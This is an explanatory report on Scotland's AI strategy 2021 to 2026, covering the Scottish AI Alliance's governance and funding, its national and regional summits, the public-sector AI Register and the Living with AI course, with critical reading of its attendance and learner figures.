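# The Scottish AI Alliance, The Data Lab and the Scottish AI Summit, 2021 to 2026

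## How the Alliance was set up, led and funded, 2019 to 2022

The Scottish AI Alliance was a partnership between the Scottish Government and The Data Lab, a publicly funded centre at the University of Edinburgh that helps organisations use data and AI. It ran for the five years of Scotland's first AI strategy, from March 2021 to March 2026, and was responsible for delivering it. A small team at The Data Lab and a few civil servants did the daily work, guided by a chair and a group of outside members. They held summits, produced a free public course on AI, wrote guidance for businesses, and asked schoolchildren and other members of the public what they wanted from AI. The Alliance was not a regulator, and the Scottish Government could not easily have made it one.

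### Why a devolved government wanted an alliance

The Scotland Act 1998 lists the matters reserved to the UK Parliament and, as a Scottish Parliament briefing explains, anything not on the list is devolved. AI involves both reserved and devolved matters. In June 2023 Richard Lochhead, then Scotland's innovation minister, called for a summit of the four UK nations on AI and noted that the Scottish Parliament had no jurisdiction over AI regulation, according to Futurescot's *Scotland's innovation minister calls for four nation summit on AI*.

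That was a little too sweeping. The WS Society's legal commentary, *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026-31*, says more carefully that Scotland can regulate AI within devolved areas, but that significant aspects remain reserved to Westminster. The government's later plans are consistent with this. In *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031*, it undertook to lobby for UK-level regulation and to review whether devolved areas needed extra safeguards. As Steel notes in *Governing AI in the legislative gap*, this leaves the government responsible for delivering health and education but without the power to regulate a technology already used in both.

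Ministers could spend, buy, teach, convene and lobby. One action in the 2021 strategy was to work out which "regulatory and financial levers" Scotland had, such as funding and procurement, and where it would have to influence others instead. The Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence strategy* justified the Alliance in more general terms, calling for "collective leadership" through an "open-to-all stakeholder group" in which businesses, economists, trade unions and partners abroad would help to shape AI in Scotland. Such a group needs no new legal powers, which was presumably part of its appeal.

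### The Data Lab and the making of the strategy

The Data Lab opened in 2014 as one of Scotland's innovation centres. According to the Scottish Funding Council's *Innovation Centres*, these centres connect academic expertise with industry, and each has a host university but works across Scotland. Their main funder is the Funding Council, which distributes public money to universities and colleges. By early 2019 The Data Lab had put about £2.4 million into 66 projects and also ran training and events.

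Fotheringham (2024), an official who helped to write the strategy, traced it in *AI Independent Review* to early 2019, when a government data group endorsed a proposal for one. Ministers then committed to it in that year's Programme for Government, their annual plan. Fotheringham mapped out the process with Steph Wright, who later became head of the Alliance.

In October 2019 the government appointed The Data Lab to co-ordinate the work. The Data Lab (2019) described its role as an "impartial convenor". Kate Forbes, then digital economy minister, chaired a steering committee of 15 members from representative bodies, including the Federation of Small Businesses, the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations and Creative Scotland. Six working groups below it would cover themes such as public services and education. The Democratic Society, which specialises in public participation, would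 design the engagement programme. In its announcement, The Data Lab also said AI could add £13 billion to economic output, but gave no source for the figure.

The AI strategy was due to launch in September 2020. Officials published a scoping document in January 2020 and opened the consultation in February, weeks before the pandemic. The engagement and the working groups then moved online, which Fotheringham recalled as slower but better for reflection. The drafters also had to take account of a new digital strategy and a review of Scotland's technology sector. The AI strategy came out on 22 March 2021, six months late, at an online event that more than 750 people attended.

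### The 38 actions

The strategy's vision was for Scotland to lead in developing and using AI that is "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive". *Trustworthy, ethical and inclusive* (2026), the Scottish AI Alliance's closing report, records that the strategy took its guiding principles from the OECD and UNICEF. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted principles for AI in 2019, and UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, had issued guidance on AI and children in 2020. The Scottish Government later described the principles as a way to ensure fairness, accountability and respect for human rights.

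An annex to the Scottish Government's *Artificial intelligence strategy* listed 38 numbered actions to achieve the vision, grouped into three tracks with three deadlines each.

| Track | First 100 days | First year | Year 2 and beyond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Alliance | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 2. Foundations for success | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| 3. AI powerhouse | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| All tracks | 7 | 18 | 13 | 38 |

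Action 1.1 was to establish the Alliance and start building a way for civil society to take part. The rest of the first track mostly covered communication, engagement and an annual State of AI report on progress. The second track covered skills, data and investment, and included encouraging the public to learn about AI from open online resources. The third aimed to get organisations to use AI, and called for a practical guide to adopting it, the Scottish AI Playbook, and for a register of the algorithms that public bodies used.

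Many of the 38 actions are hard to fail, because none has a budget or a numerical target and several consist of developing a plan, beginning work or working with partners. The government could therefore report an action as complete without anyone knowing how many people or companies it had reached. Most of the figures for reach came from the Alliance instead.

### Four circles on paper, two in practice

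The strategy proposed an Alliance of four "Circles". The Leadership Circle, senior figures recruited through an open call, would oversee everything. The Delivery Circle, drawn from the AI community and related businesses, would carry out the programmes of work. The Community Circle, open to anyone interested, would help with engagement and give feedback. The Support Circle, staffed by the government and The Data Lab, would handle administration, finance and the website.

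Recruitment for the Leadership Circle began on the day of the launch, with a deadline of 19 April. The division of labour had already shifted slightly, as the call for applicants gave the task of delivering the strategy to the Support Circle as well as the Delivery Circle (Scottish AI Alliance, 2021).

On 7 June the Scottish AI Alliance (2021) announced the Leadership Circle's 13 members, who first met that day with Forbes present. Four came from universities and one from a further education college. Others worked for companies such as the professional services firm EY, the law firm Burness Paull and Kheiron Medical Technologies. The strategy had mentioned trade unions, but nobody on the list had a union affiliation. The group agreed to meet quarterly.

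*Communications and Engagement*, part of the Scottish AI Alliance's first-year report, describes the Support Circle as the Alliance's executive, a partnership between The Data Lab and the AI policy team in the government's Digital Directorate. The Data Lab began recruiting in May 2021. A project manager, a communications and events officer and an administrator started in August, under the head of the Support Circle.

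The Delivery and Community Circles, by contrast, had become "an interested group of critical friends" by the end of the first year. In November 2021 the Alliance moved them onto The Data Lab's online community, a free discussion platform, and asked for their views on the Playbook. Larger pieces of work would go out to paid tender, and members of the two Circles could bid like anyone else. There is a decent argument for paying people for serious work rather than relying on volunteers with day jobs to run a national programme, but the change left a handful of staff to deliver the national strategy.

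Most of those staff worked for the University of Edinburgh, because The Data Lab is part of it. The government's members of the team were civil servants. In 2024 the university advertised for a web developer for the Alliance at £39,347 to £46,974 a year, on a contract ending on 31 March 2026 (*SAIA Digital Products Developer*, 2024). The closing report credits nine people at The Data Lab and five in government over the full five years, though they did not all serve at the same time. The Alliance's team page at one point listed four people from The Data Lab and three officials.

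### Who led it, and who answered to whom

Gillian Docherty, then chief executive of The Data Lab, was the Alliance's first chair. The Scottish Government's launch announcement, *Unlocking the potential of artificial intelligence*, named Docherty to the post.

The Data Lab had co-ordinated the strategy that created the Alliance. Staff from The Data Lab ran the Alliance, and The Data Lab's chief executive, Docherty, chaired the group that oversaw them. One of the 38 actions was to "accelerate and scale" services from The Data Lab and other partners. None of this was secret, and there is no sign of impropriety. Ministers wanted the Alliance running within 100 days, and Docherty knew the subject and the people. But neither the launch announcement nor the June press release mentioned any arrangement for keeping Docherty's two roles separate.

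The overlap lasted about ten months. Futurescot's *Gillian Docherty steps down as CEO of The Data Lab* reported that Docherty would leave in January 2022 and join the University of Strathclyde as chief commercial officer in February. During the overlap, the Leadership Circle was recruited, the team was hired and the first assessment of progress was published. In December 2021, Docherty and King (2021) wrote in *An AI-dvent Calendar?* that the Alliance had completed all of the actions for the first 100 days. Docherty and Albert King, the government's Chief Data Officer, were reporting on work for which their own organisations were responsible.

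From early 2022 the chair came from outside the partnership. Docherty finished a two-year term in March 2023, and at that month's summit in Glasgow a minister announced the successor as Catriona Campbell of EY, a member of the Leadership Circle since June 2021 (Scottish AI Alliance, *Catriona Campbell from EY announced as new chair*). The closing report names no other chairs. Steph Wright, based at The Data Lab, headed the team until the Alliance closed.

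In the government, King was deputy Chief Data Officer from 2019 and then Chief Data Officer for more than two years. By the end of August 2022, King was leaving for the National Health Service. Tom Wilkinson had been in the job for only a month when writing *The future of data in Scotland* in March 2023 (Wilkinson, 2023), and so took over around the start of February.

The lines of accountability changed too. Under the 2021 design, ministers were accountable for delivering the strategy and would advise the Scottish Parliament. The Leadership Circle reported directly to ministers, which formally put outsiders between them and the staff. In practice the Circle, later renamed the Leadership Group, had a weaker role. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Leadership Group* describes it as a non-executive body that gave "guidance and prioritisation" to the team. By spring 2024 the Alliance listed Lochhead,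 the responsible minister, and Wilkinson on the same page as the outside members, and it is hard to see how the group could report to a minister who belonged to it.

A smaller Governance Group took over after the Leadership Group's term ended in March 2024. The Scottish AI Alliance's *SAIA Announce New Governance Group* lists Wilkinson and Heather Thomson, then interim chief executive of The Data Lab, as the Alliance's two senior responsible officers. In British government, a senior responsible officer is the named person who answers for a programme's delivery. The Scottish Digital Academy's *Think Data and AI* (2025) reports that a chair appointed by ministers and the two officers still oversaw the Alliance in November 2025.

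This arrangement was clearer than the first because each partner now had one identifiable person who was accountable. It was also less independent. The two organisations that ran the Alliance also formally oversaw it, and the outside members, who provided what the announcement called "strategic oversight", lacked the direct line to ministers that the 2021 strategy had promised them.

### Who paid

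Public money paid for the Alliance, but the total is unclear. No figure for it has been found in freedom-of-information releases or parliamentary answers, and the closing report does not give income or spending. The Scottish Budget's detailed tables or the government's spending data may include the total.

The nearest published figures are for The Data Lab as a whole. The University of Edinburgh's *Data Lab benefits from £13.5m funding boost* reported an award of up to £13.5 million over five years from April 2019. Up to £9.5 million came from the Scottish Funding Council, £2.5 million from the economic development agency Scottish Enterprise, £1 million from the government's Digital Directorate and £500,000 from Highlands and Islands Enterprise. In 2025–26 the Funding Council gave The Data Lab £2 million. The first award predates the strategy, and both supported The Data Lab's wider work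 with businesses and universities, so neither figure is the Alliance's budget.

The 2021 strategy also gives little information about how the Alliance's running costs were funded. It mentioned £110 million for data infrastructure, but that was part of a separate investment plan. DIGIT reported that Forbes announced a new fund for AI and data-driven innovation at the launch, with details to follow, but nothing links that fund to the Alliance's running costs.

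Four people on the pay range advertised for a developer in 2024 would together earn about £157,000 to £188,000 a year, before pensions and employer's taxes. This is a rough estimate of The Data Lab's side of the payroll, since the head would probably have earned more and a junior officer less. It leaves out the costs of the civil servants, the summits, the websites and everything the Alliance commissioned from others.

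In November 2025 someone asked the government for a wide range of information, including the total public expenditure on "any AI systems, services or strategies". The government declined to give a figure in its reply of 22 December, published as *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026). Officials said they would have to search all of the government's records, which would cost more than £600, the limit above which Scottish law lets a public body refuse a request. They suggested a narrower question.

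The request did not single out the Alliance, so little can be inferred about it from the refusal. A narrower request might well have succeeded. In December 2025 another requester asked how much Research Data Scotland, a partner in the 2021 strategy, had received since its creation, and officials answered within about a month. The Scottish Government's *Research Data Scotland funding query* (2026) gives the sum for each year and a total of £15.7 million from 2021 to 2026. Without a similar answer for the Alliance, nobody outside the partnership can work out how much public money was spent per summit place or course learner.

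## The Scottish AI Summits, the mid-term review and the AI Register, 2022 to 2025

The Scottish AI Summit, the Alliance's main public event, was a national conference in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Alliance then took a smaller version to four cities. During this period, a minister asked the Alliance's own Leadership Group to review Scotland's approach to AI, and the government began requiring its departments to list the AI systems they used.

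### Three national summits

The first summit took place on 30 March 2022, online and at Dynamic Earth, a science attraction in Edinburgh. It had 62 speakers, panellists and facilitators. According to the call for content in the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Summit*, the Alliance asked people working in AI to propose sessions, and its staff judged the proposals. The Alliance's *Videos & Photos* lists five keynotes, nine panels and three workshops, on subjects from healthcare and start-ups to open data and old age.

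Kate Forbes, by then finance secretary, opened the day by calling public trust "absolutely essential" to unlocking AI's potential (Futurescot, *Kate Forbes says securing public's trust essential to unlock potential of AI*, 2022). Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, spoke about putting principles into practice. Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre for AI and robotics, spoke by video link about policing. Behr wrote in *The Next Steps for Scotland and its AI Ambitions* that police forces need help to get through the volume of data they hold, but that facial recognition and predictive policing bring risks of mass surveillance and racial bias. The Alliance published its first State of AI report the same day, and Albert King launched a website for the Scottish AI Playbook.

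The second summit was bigger and ran over two days, 28 and 29 March 2023, at the University of Strathclyde's Technology and Innovation Centre in Glasgow and online. Steph Wright told DIGIT that it had "experts from all over the world". It had separate tracks for community, economy and technology, each chaired by a Leadership Group member named in the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Summit 2023 Call for Content Info Session*. The Alliance charged for tickets and offered an early-bird saving of £51 when it announced the keynote speakers in its *Scottish AI Summit*. The speakers included Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, Toju Duke of Google and Viktoria Prantauer, a patient advocate and AI entrepreneur.

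ChatGPT was four months old by then, and it dominated The Sunday Post's preview. Mhairi Aitken, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told the newspaper that most big AI conferences put innovation "front and centre" and leave ethics to a few side panels, whereas ethics was central to this summit. Aitken was not a neutral judge, because she was working with the Alliance on its children's project, but the programmes support her claim. The main announcement in Glasgow was Catriona Campbell's appointment as chair. The Alliance also planned to show a trailer for Living with AI there and let people register interest in the course, according to its second-year report.

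The Alliance returned to Dynamic Earth for the third summit, a one-day event on 28 March 2024, despite an earlier plan to use a different city each year. It built the programme from the public's responses to five questions. Its ticket announcement, *Scottish AI Summit 2024*, lists the questions, which include "Who should regulate AI?" and "When will we trust AI?"

The Scottish AI Alliance's session list, *Scottish AI Summit 2024*, opens with a keynote by Rachel Coldicutt, a researcher and strategist, on making AI work for "8 billion people not 8 billionaires". Oyidiya Oji of the European Network Against Racism gave another keynote. Abeba Birhane, whom the Alliance had also announced as a keynote speaker, is not on the list. Workshops covered bias in generative AI and ethics in procurement. The list has nothing comparable to the 2022 programme's panel on helping young AI companies to grow.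 The summit was becoming more of an ethics conference just as ministers were growing more interested in getting businesses to use AI.

### Children on stage, salespeople off it

In 2022 a panel discussed why and how to involve children in AI, and a year later children spoke on stage themselves. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* says the group of 13 came from four schools and represented almost 100 children who had spent six months investigating AI and children's rights. They presented a "News Report" to the whole conference, according to the Children's Parliament's *ScotAISummit*. Members of the Children's Parliament spoke again in 2024, when the charity Young Scot also ran a session on a survey of young people. Giving children a full session in the main hall, which is unusual at a technology conference, meant that policymakers had to listen to them.

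The Alliance also had rules about who could appear. According to its *Impact Report* (2025), it was "firmly committed to maintaining gender balances", banned sales and product pitches, and did not let people pay for a platform.

Heriot-Watt University's *The National Robotarium at the Scottish AI Summit* says that the Robotarium, a robotics centre, sponsored the 2022 summit and showed its robots in the exhibition there. This did not break the rule against selling speaking slots, which was narrower than it might sound because a sponsor could still have a stand.

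### Four regional summits and no fourth national one

From June 2024 the Alliance held shorter events, each built around industries that mattered locally. Three of the four cities were outside the Central Belt, the populous strip that contains Edinburgh and Glasgow. The Scottish AI Alliance gives these themes and ticket numbers:

| City | Date | Themes | Tickets registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen | 20 June 2024 | Healthcare and energy | 62 |
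| Dundee | 5 September 2024 | Agriculture and the creative industries | 107 |
| Glasgow | 11 December 2024 | Sustainability and space | 200 |
| Inverness | 12 March 2025 | Hospitality and tourism | 138 |
| Total | | | 507 |

The format was modest. The Dundee programme, published in the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Summit*, ran from 12:30, when doors opened, to 17:00. It included a talk on farming technology, a panel on the creative industries, a talk on medical technology and a talk by a university's dean of teaching. Steph Wright gave the welcome and moderated the panel, and there was a half-hour presentation on the Alliance itself. People who went to the Aberdeen and Inverness events also described them as afternoon events.

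There was no national summit in 2025. The Scottish AI Alliance's closing report lists national summits only for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Alliance's plans for 2025–26 mention a regional summit in Dumfries for the rural economy but no national one, and the Dumfries summit is not on the closing report's list either. In January 2026 the Alliance ran workshops for rural businesses in Inverness, Dundee and Gretna, which is in the same region as Dumfries, as part of a government programme on AI adoption. These workshops may have replaced the Dumfries summit.

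The Public Sector Data & AI Summit 2026 has a similar name to the Scottish AI Summit, but Holyrood, a separate organiser, ran it. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Events* lists the summit but states that the Alliance did not host everything on the page.

### How many people came

The regional figures are fairly reliable. The closing report gives "400+" attendees from 507 registrations, a turnout of at least 79 per cent. It wrongly dates all four events to 2024, although the Inverness event took place in March 2025. The attendance total must include Inverness, because the other three events had only 369 registrations between them.

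The national figures are harder to interpret. The Scottish AI Alliance's first-year report gives "over 700 delegates" for 2022, and Futurescot reported 200 people in the room and 500 online, so the 700 includes the online audience. It may also be a count of registrations, because the report came out on the day of the summit, before the final attendance could be known.

The closing report puts attendance at all three national summits at "1,000+". If that includes everyone who watched online in 2022, it leaves about 300 people for the next two summits combined, unless the actual total was well above 1,000. Attendance may well have fallen, but 300 would be low for two conferences, one of which ran for two days. If the total counts only people who came in person, the first summit contributed 200 and the other two averaged at least 400 each, but this would mean the Alliance had changed its way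 of counting without explaining the change. The closing report does not give a figure for each year, but the Scottish AI Alliance's *State of AI Report 23-24* has a chapter on the summit that may include one.

The Data Lab's *Scottish AI Alliance* (2026) gives a total of "over 1,400 stakeholders" for all seven summits, which looks like the sum of the two round numbers. If so, anyone who went to three summits was counted three times. It is safest to read the figure as at least 1,400 attendances by an unknown number of people.

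After the events, 60 per cent of attendees in Dundee and 50 per cent in Glasgow told the Alliance they felt "more certain about AI and its impact on society". The Impact Report does not give the number of people who answered, and it has no equivalent figures for Aberdeen or Inverness. If all 107 Dundee ticket holders had attended and responded, 60 per cent would be 64 people.

Certainty is also an odd goal. Someone could leave the event more certain that AI will wreck their industry, or more certain of something false, and a good talk on a contested subject might leave people less sure. Asking a few factual questions before and after the event would have better tested whether people had learned anything.

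### A review by the people in charge

In its State of AI report of spring 2023, the Scottish AI Alliance promised only a "light touch" update of the strategy's actions midway through, and the foreword argued against a change of course. In June 2023, as public interest in generative AI grew, Richard Lochhead commissioned a larger review to establish what Scotland needed to know to get the most out of AI while controlling its risks.

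The Scottish AI Alliance published *Advancing AI for Scotland* in 2024, with the words "Independent Review" and "Initial Report" on the cover. A project group of volunteers from the Leadership Group carried out the review, supported by officials from the government's Digital Directorate. The group reused evidence from the making of the strategy, searched the web and the research literature, went to conferences and took contributions from other Leadership Group members. It sorted the material into seven themes, discussed it and turned its observations into recommendations.

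Their first conclusion was that Scotland should keep the vision of "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI. They were pleased with the growth of university courses and research centres, and thought the Alliance had proved valuable as a focal point for people working in AI. But they also found that work on the AI strategy did not fit closely enough with the government's other strategies for technology and the economy, that relations with the UK Government needed strengthening, and that nobody had a full picture of Scotland's AI research.

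The reviewers also noted that there was little Scottish data on public concern about AI, so they assumed that opinion in Scotland was broadly like opinion elsewhere. The lack of data is striking because the strategy depended on public trust and was nearly three years old.

There were 21 recommendations under the seven themes:

- **People and society (4):** keep talking to the public, especially marginalised groups, and measure trust regularly, perhaps with an "AI Trust Index".
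- **Public sector (3):** use government projects to develop skills, and make the Public Sector AI Task Force the place to share good practice.
- **Business (4):** give companies practical help, pick a few existing strengths to build up, and find investment for ambitious AI firms.
- **Research (2):** find out who is doing AI research and encourage them to work together.
- **Leadership (4):** refresh Scotland's "AI brand", recruit a network of AI Champions, build international links and reform the Alliance's own structure.
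- **Skills (3):** plan for AI skills from school through to the workplace.
- **Tech infrastructure (1):** take AI into account in all upgrades, including data centres and supercomputers.

These recommendations are weak partly because few people would object to any of them. Like the 38 actions of 2021, they have no budgets or numerical targets. The reviewers did not recommend stopping anything.

The reviewers came from outside government, but they were not independent of the Alliance. The foreword describes the Leadership Group as the body that "leads on delivery of the Strategy", so its members were reviewing a programme for which they were partly responsible. The minister who commissioned them was in charge of AI policy, and the officials who helped them came from the directorate that ran the Alliance with The Data Lab. The reviewers raised the possibility of putting the Alliance "on a more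 substantive footing". They may well have been right, and volunteers who know the field are a sensible source of advice, but their praise for the Alliance is not independent evidence that it was working.

The Scottish AI Alliance's *Independent Review of AI in Scotland* (2024) records that a call for views ran from 26 January to 29 February 2024 and drew 52 responses, most of them broadly supportive. The Alliance then presented the report to the government and expected a formal response that spring.

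Lochhead (2024) first gave an interim answer in the foreword to the third State of AI report, supporting the recommendations and promising that "a full Scottish Government response will follow". Lochhead's three priorities were helping businesses to benefit from AI, giving people access to education and skills, and keeping up with technical infrastructure. The Alliance reorganised itself without waiting for the finished review or the full response, both of which may have come later.

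### Fewer overseers and a new kind of report

By the end of March 2024 the Scottish AI Alliance had decided that the actions in the 2021 strategy were "not as relevant" as they had been. Its *Beyond Year 3* (2024) replaced them with objectives under three headings: empowering people, supporting businesses and organisations, and informing policy. One objective was to work with unions and workers' rights groups, which were missing from the original Leadership Circle.

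A Governance Group of five replaced the Leadership Group. According to the Scottish AI Alliance, its members came from the University of Glasgow, Google DeepMind, the law firm DLA Piper and the technology companies CreateFuture and Kythera.AI. Michael Boniface of Kythera.AI had also been a member of the Leadership Group, and had chaired a track at the 2023 summit in that role. The Alliance also planned advisory groups for communities, businesses, and skills and education. The closing report includes thanks to the members of a Community Advisory Group but does not list the other two groups.

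The change in reporting probably mattered more. The State of AI reports had reported progress against the strategy's numbered actions, though these were vague. From 2025 the Alliance instead published an Impact Report, which counts learners, downloads, visits and tickets and quotes satisfied participants. The new report is easier to read, but in switching to it the Alliance dropped the only published measure of its progress that it had not chosen for itself after the fact.

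### The AI Register

The 2021 strategy had also promised a register of the algorithms that public bodies used. The Scottish AI Register went online in March 2023. Its public website explains what each system does, why it exists, what data it relies on and how it reaches decisions. It also covers the risks of error and bias, where humans oversee the system, and how to challenge a decision. Members of the public can ask questions or leave feedback. Officials have a separate area with guidance on risk and policy. Carolyne Thomson, a government official, described both parts of the register to MSPs in April 2024, according to minutes in the Scottish Parliament's *Cross-Party Group on Science and Technology* (2024).

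Registration was voluntary for the first year. In spring 2024 Lochhead announced that the government would phase in compulsory registration, "making Scotland the first part of the UK to do so". The closing report widened this claim to the first country in the world, but offers no comparison with other countries to support it. Even the narrower claim depends on what counts as a register and as compulsory, because the UK Government also had an Algorithmic Transparency Standard, which the Alliance had helped to pilot in its first year.

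The Register's cost has been published, which is unusual for anything connected with the Alliance. A freedom-of-information reply of May 2024, the Scottish Government's *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation* (2024), shows that the government spent £236,989 on designing and building the Register through CivTech, its programme for getting companies to solve public-sector problems. It had since paid a further £97,320 under a contract to manage, develop and maintain the Register, bringing the total to that point to £334,309. The Finnish company Saidot did the work in both stages.

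In 2025 the Register listed 22 uses of AI. That is roughly £15,000 per entry, although the money also paid for the officials' area and the figure excludes spending after May 2024. A year later the closing report gave "20+" uses and "8,000+" website visits, compared with 22 and 8,484 in the Impact Report. Either the Alliance reused the old figures or the Register had hardly grown.

Twenty-two entries is a small number two years after the launch and one year after the mandate. The mandate applied to the Scottish Government and its core agencies. The first phase did not include councils and health boards, which run many of the services where an algorithm might affect someone directly, although officials were in contact with them. The Register may be a fair record of what central government was using. Finding out how much AI it missed would require asking public bodies what they use and comparing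 their answers with the Register.

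## The Living with AI course and other public engagement, 2022 to 2026

One of the 38 actions in the 2021 strategy was to encourage the public to learn about AI from open online resources. The Scottish AI Alliance published a page of links, which would have been enough to meet this action. Its *Children and young people* offers activity packs for schools and links to two free University of Helsinki courses for adults, Elements of AI and Ethics of AI.

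In its second year the Alliance decided to make its own course, Living with AI. *Programme 4*, a chapter of the Alliance's second-year report, says staff had searched online and found too little free, credible material that explained AI from a non-technical point of view. The gap was narrower than that suggests, since anyone could take the Helsinki ethics course. But neither Finnish course used Scottish examples, and people who are nervous of technology may not think of signing up with a university.

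### One course, several launch dates

The Alliance's staff drafted an outline for the course, and a working group of academics and charities reviewed it. We and AI, a UK non-profit that promotes AI literacy, developed the written content. The Data Lab paid for the course and hosted it on Canvas, the learning system it already used. The credits list the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Society of Edinburgh as "branding partners".

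Sources give different launch dates because the Alliance announced the course well before anyone could take it. In March 2023 the Scottish AI Alliance's *Get ready to start Living with AI* announced the launch of a new course in its headline, but only the trailer came out that month, at the Glasgow summit. The first learners were due to start in late May or early June. The course opened on 12 September 2023, according to the Alliance's *Living with AI*, which says staff wanted to fix problems that testers had found, improve the videos and reach people at the start of the academic year.

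The first run had a live timetable, with weekly online "Ask the Expert" sessions (the Scottish AI Alliance's *Free Online Course "Living with AI" Encourages Engagement and Familiarity*). A second run began on 15 January 2024. We and AI said that the team had refreshed all the content and would release it at once so that people could go at their own pace (AIhub's *We and AI free online course “Living with AI” is back*, 2024).

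On the sign-up page, learners were asked to finish by 17 March, though the Impact Report says the first cohort ended in May. The course then seems to have been closed to individuals for about ten months, while public interest in AI was very high. The Scottish AI Alliance relaunched it on 1 March 2025 with updated material and help from Skills Development Scotland, the national skills agency.

### What a learner got

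The course was for anyone over 16 and assumed no technical background. We and AI aimed the text at the average reading age of the public. There were five modules of about two hours each:

1. What is AI?
2. How can AI be trustworthy, ethical and inclusive?
3. AI in our society
4. Working with AI
5. AI and our future

Each module consisted of short units. Learners read articles, watched or listened to experts, did exercises to reflect on what they had heard, and took a quiz. They earned badges for quizzes and forum discussions, and a digital certificate at the end. The films featured more than 25 experts from fields including policing, human rights law, food systems and healthcare. The aim was to let people judge uses of AI for themselves and take part in decisions about it, not to teach them to operate particular tools.

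The title of the second module comes from the government's slogan, and its question of how AI can be trustworthy presupposes that it can be. One learner nonetheless praised the course as a "trustworthy and neutral space", and others liked its balance. Choosing a non-profit to write the course and keeping technology companies out of it probably contributed to this impression.

### Licensing partners

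Organisations could also host the course on their own learning systems for their staff or students. These licensing partners received it free as a package. The Alliance began with colleges in 2024, and FE News' *Embedding AI for college educators and learners in Scotland* reported a trial at West Lothian College.

Living with AI had two partners at its relaunch in March 2025 and 17 by the time the Scottish AI Alliance wrote its Impact Report, before June that year. They included City of Glasgow College, Glasgow School of Art, the Scottish Library and Information Council and the Scottish Government. Most of the interest came by word of mouth, while the Alliance was aiming its marketing at individuals. Organisations could easily agree to a free course, but their interest is still some of the better evidence that it met a need.

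The published number of organisations then stopped growing. The Alliance was in talks with six more in spring 2025, but its closing report a year later still gives 17. The ten-hour course may have been too long for busy staff. Organisations had asked for something shorter, and the Alliance responded with micro-courses introducing AI and covering AI and the climate. It had also planned a pilot with private companies, but the closing report does not mention it.

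### How many people took it

By spring 2025 the Alliance had recorded more than 1,500 individual learners and a completion rate of 34 per cent. If that rate applies to all of them, about 510 people finished the course.

The 34 per cent completion rate may not apply to everyone who started the course. An earlier progress report gave a rate of around 15 per cent for just over 1,000 starters, or about 150 people. For the total to reach 510, another 360 people would have had to finish while only about 500 joined. That is possible, since some of the early starters were probably still working through the material when the Alliance calculated the first rate. But if the 34 per cent covers only those who joined after the relaunch, the total is nearer 320. A reasonable estimate is that between 320 and 510 people completed the course, in a country of more than five million.

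The Alliance called its completion rate "nearly 3x the industry average (13%)". According to a footnote in the earlier progress report, that average is a median of 12.6 per cent from a 2015 study by Jordan. The same footnote cites a 2019 study by Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente that put completion of large open online courses at 3 to 6 per cent. To its credit, the Alliance chose the tougher comparison. The comparison is still loose, because people are more likely to finish ten hours of beginner's material than a term of university-level work, and a high completion rate is easier to get with a small group of keen volunteers.

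Much larger numbers come from the licensing partners. The Scottish AI Alliance's closing report says that more than 17,000 learners "have access" to the course through them. Three weeks after the strategy ended, The Data Lab wrote that the course "has reached over 16,000 learners". These claims are very different, because someone has access as soon as their employer or college loads the course onto its system, even if they never hear about it. Access doesn't show that someone enrolled or finished, and even a completion rate doesn't show whether anyone learned anything.

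Neither organisation says how many of the partners' staff and students enrolled or finished, or explains why the figure for people reached is so close to the figure for people with access. The Data Lab probably described an access figure as reach. If so, the 16,000 does not measure how many people opened the course and should not be added to the 1,500.

No published test compares what learners knew before and after the course, though it has drawn many enthusiastic comments. According to the early progress report, the course had attracted a diverse group by gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation and disability, but needed a better spread of ages and levels of education. The plain language was presumably meant partly for people with little formal education.

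### "The only initiative of its kind"

According to the closing report, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity that works on poverty, acknowledged Living with AI as the only public AI literacy initiative of its kind in the UK. The most likely source of this praise is an essay on the foundation's website, *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, in which Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia call for a UK public education strategy that technology companies do not dictate. The foundation has since ended its AI programme, which included four essays on the stories people tell about AI.

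Tania Duarte founded We and AI, which developed the course's content. If this essay is the source, the praise came from one of the course's makers, and the foundation only published it. We and AI made a similar claim in January 2024, writing that "very few (if any)" courses shared its combination of features, including being part of a national commitment. The Alliance had also called the course the only one of its type in the UK. That may be true, but most courses could be called unique if their type were defined narrowly enough.

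The course continued in some form after the Alliance ended. In April 2026 The Data Lab described it as "now hosted by 17 partner organisations", though this may repeat the closing report's figure. The Data Lab did not say whether members of the public could still sign up on their own.

### Children's rights and AI

The Alliance's longest public engagement project was with children and ran from 2022 to 2025. Its partners were the Alan Turing Institute and the Children's Parliament, a charity that helps children take part in decisions that affect them. A ten-year-old from Glasgow gave the reason for the project in the first-stage report from the Alliance and its partners: "it is good to learn new things when they affect our lives."

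Children's Parliament (2026) describes the project's three stages in its final report. Children first learned about AI and their rights, then looked at real uses of AI and decided what needed to change, and finally helped make resources for others. According to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Children and AI Project*, the main groups were in Shetland, Glasgow, Doune and Leith, so the project reached well beyond the big cities. The project also ran a national survey, which more than 1,200 children answered.

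The closing report says over 140 children in the last three years of primary school took part. The Impact Report gives a similar figure, 141, but for 2024–25 alone, when the team spent 19 days in six schools. Since almost 100 children had already taken part in the first six months, one of the two reports may give the wrong period for its figure.

The second stage produced twelve Calls to Action for adults in positions of power. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Children’s Rights and AI Project Reaches Major Milestone* describes them as the steps children want adults to take to uphold their rights as AI develops. The children's main concerns included fairness and bias, safety and security, and the use of AI in schools. The children presented their work at two national summits, and the partners shared the Calls to Action with more than 2,500 adults at 28 events. The Impact Report says the project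 had "started to influence policies" in charities and voluntary organisations, but does not name any of the policies.

Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* offers resources from the last stage. These are a five-module guide for adults who develop or use AI and, for teachers, six lesson plans, real-life scenarios and animated videos made by the children. Users opened the guide more than 800 times in its first six months.

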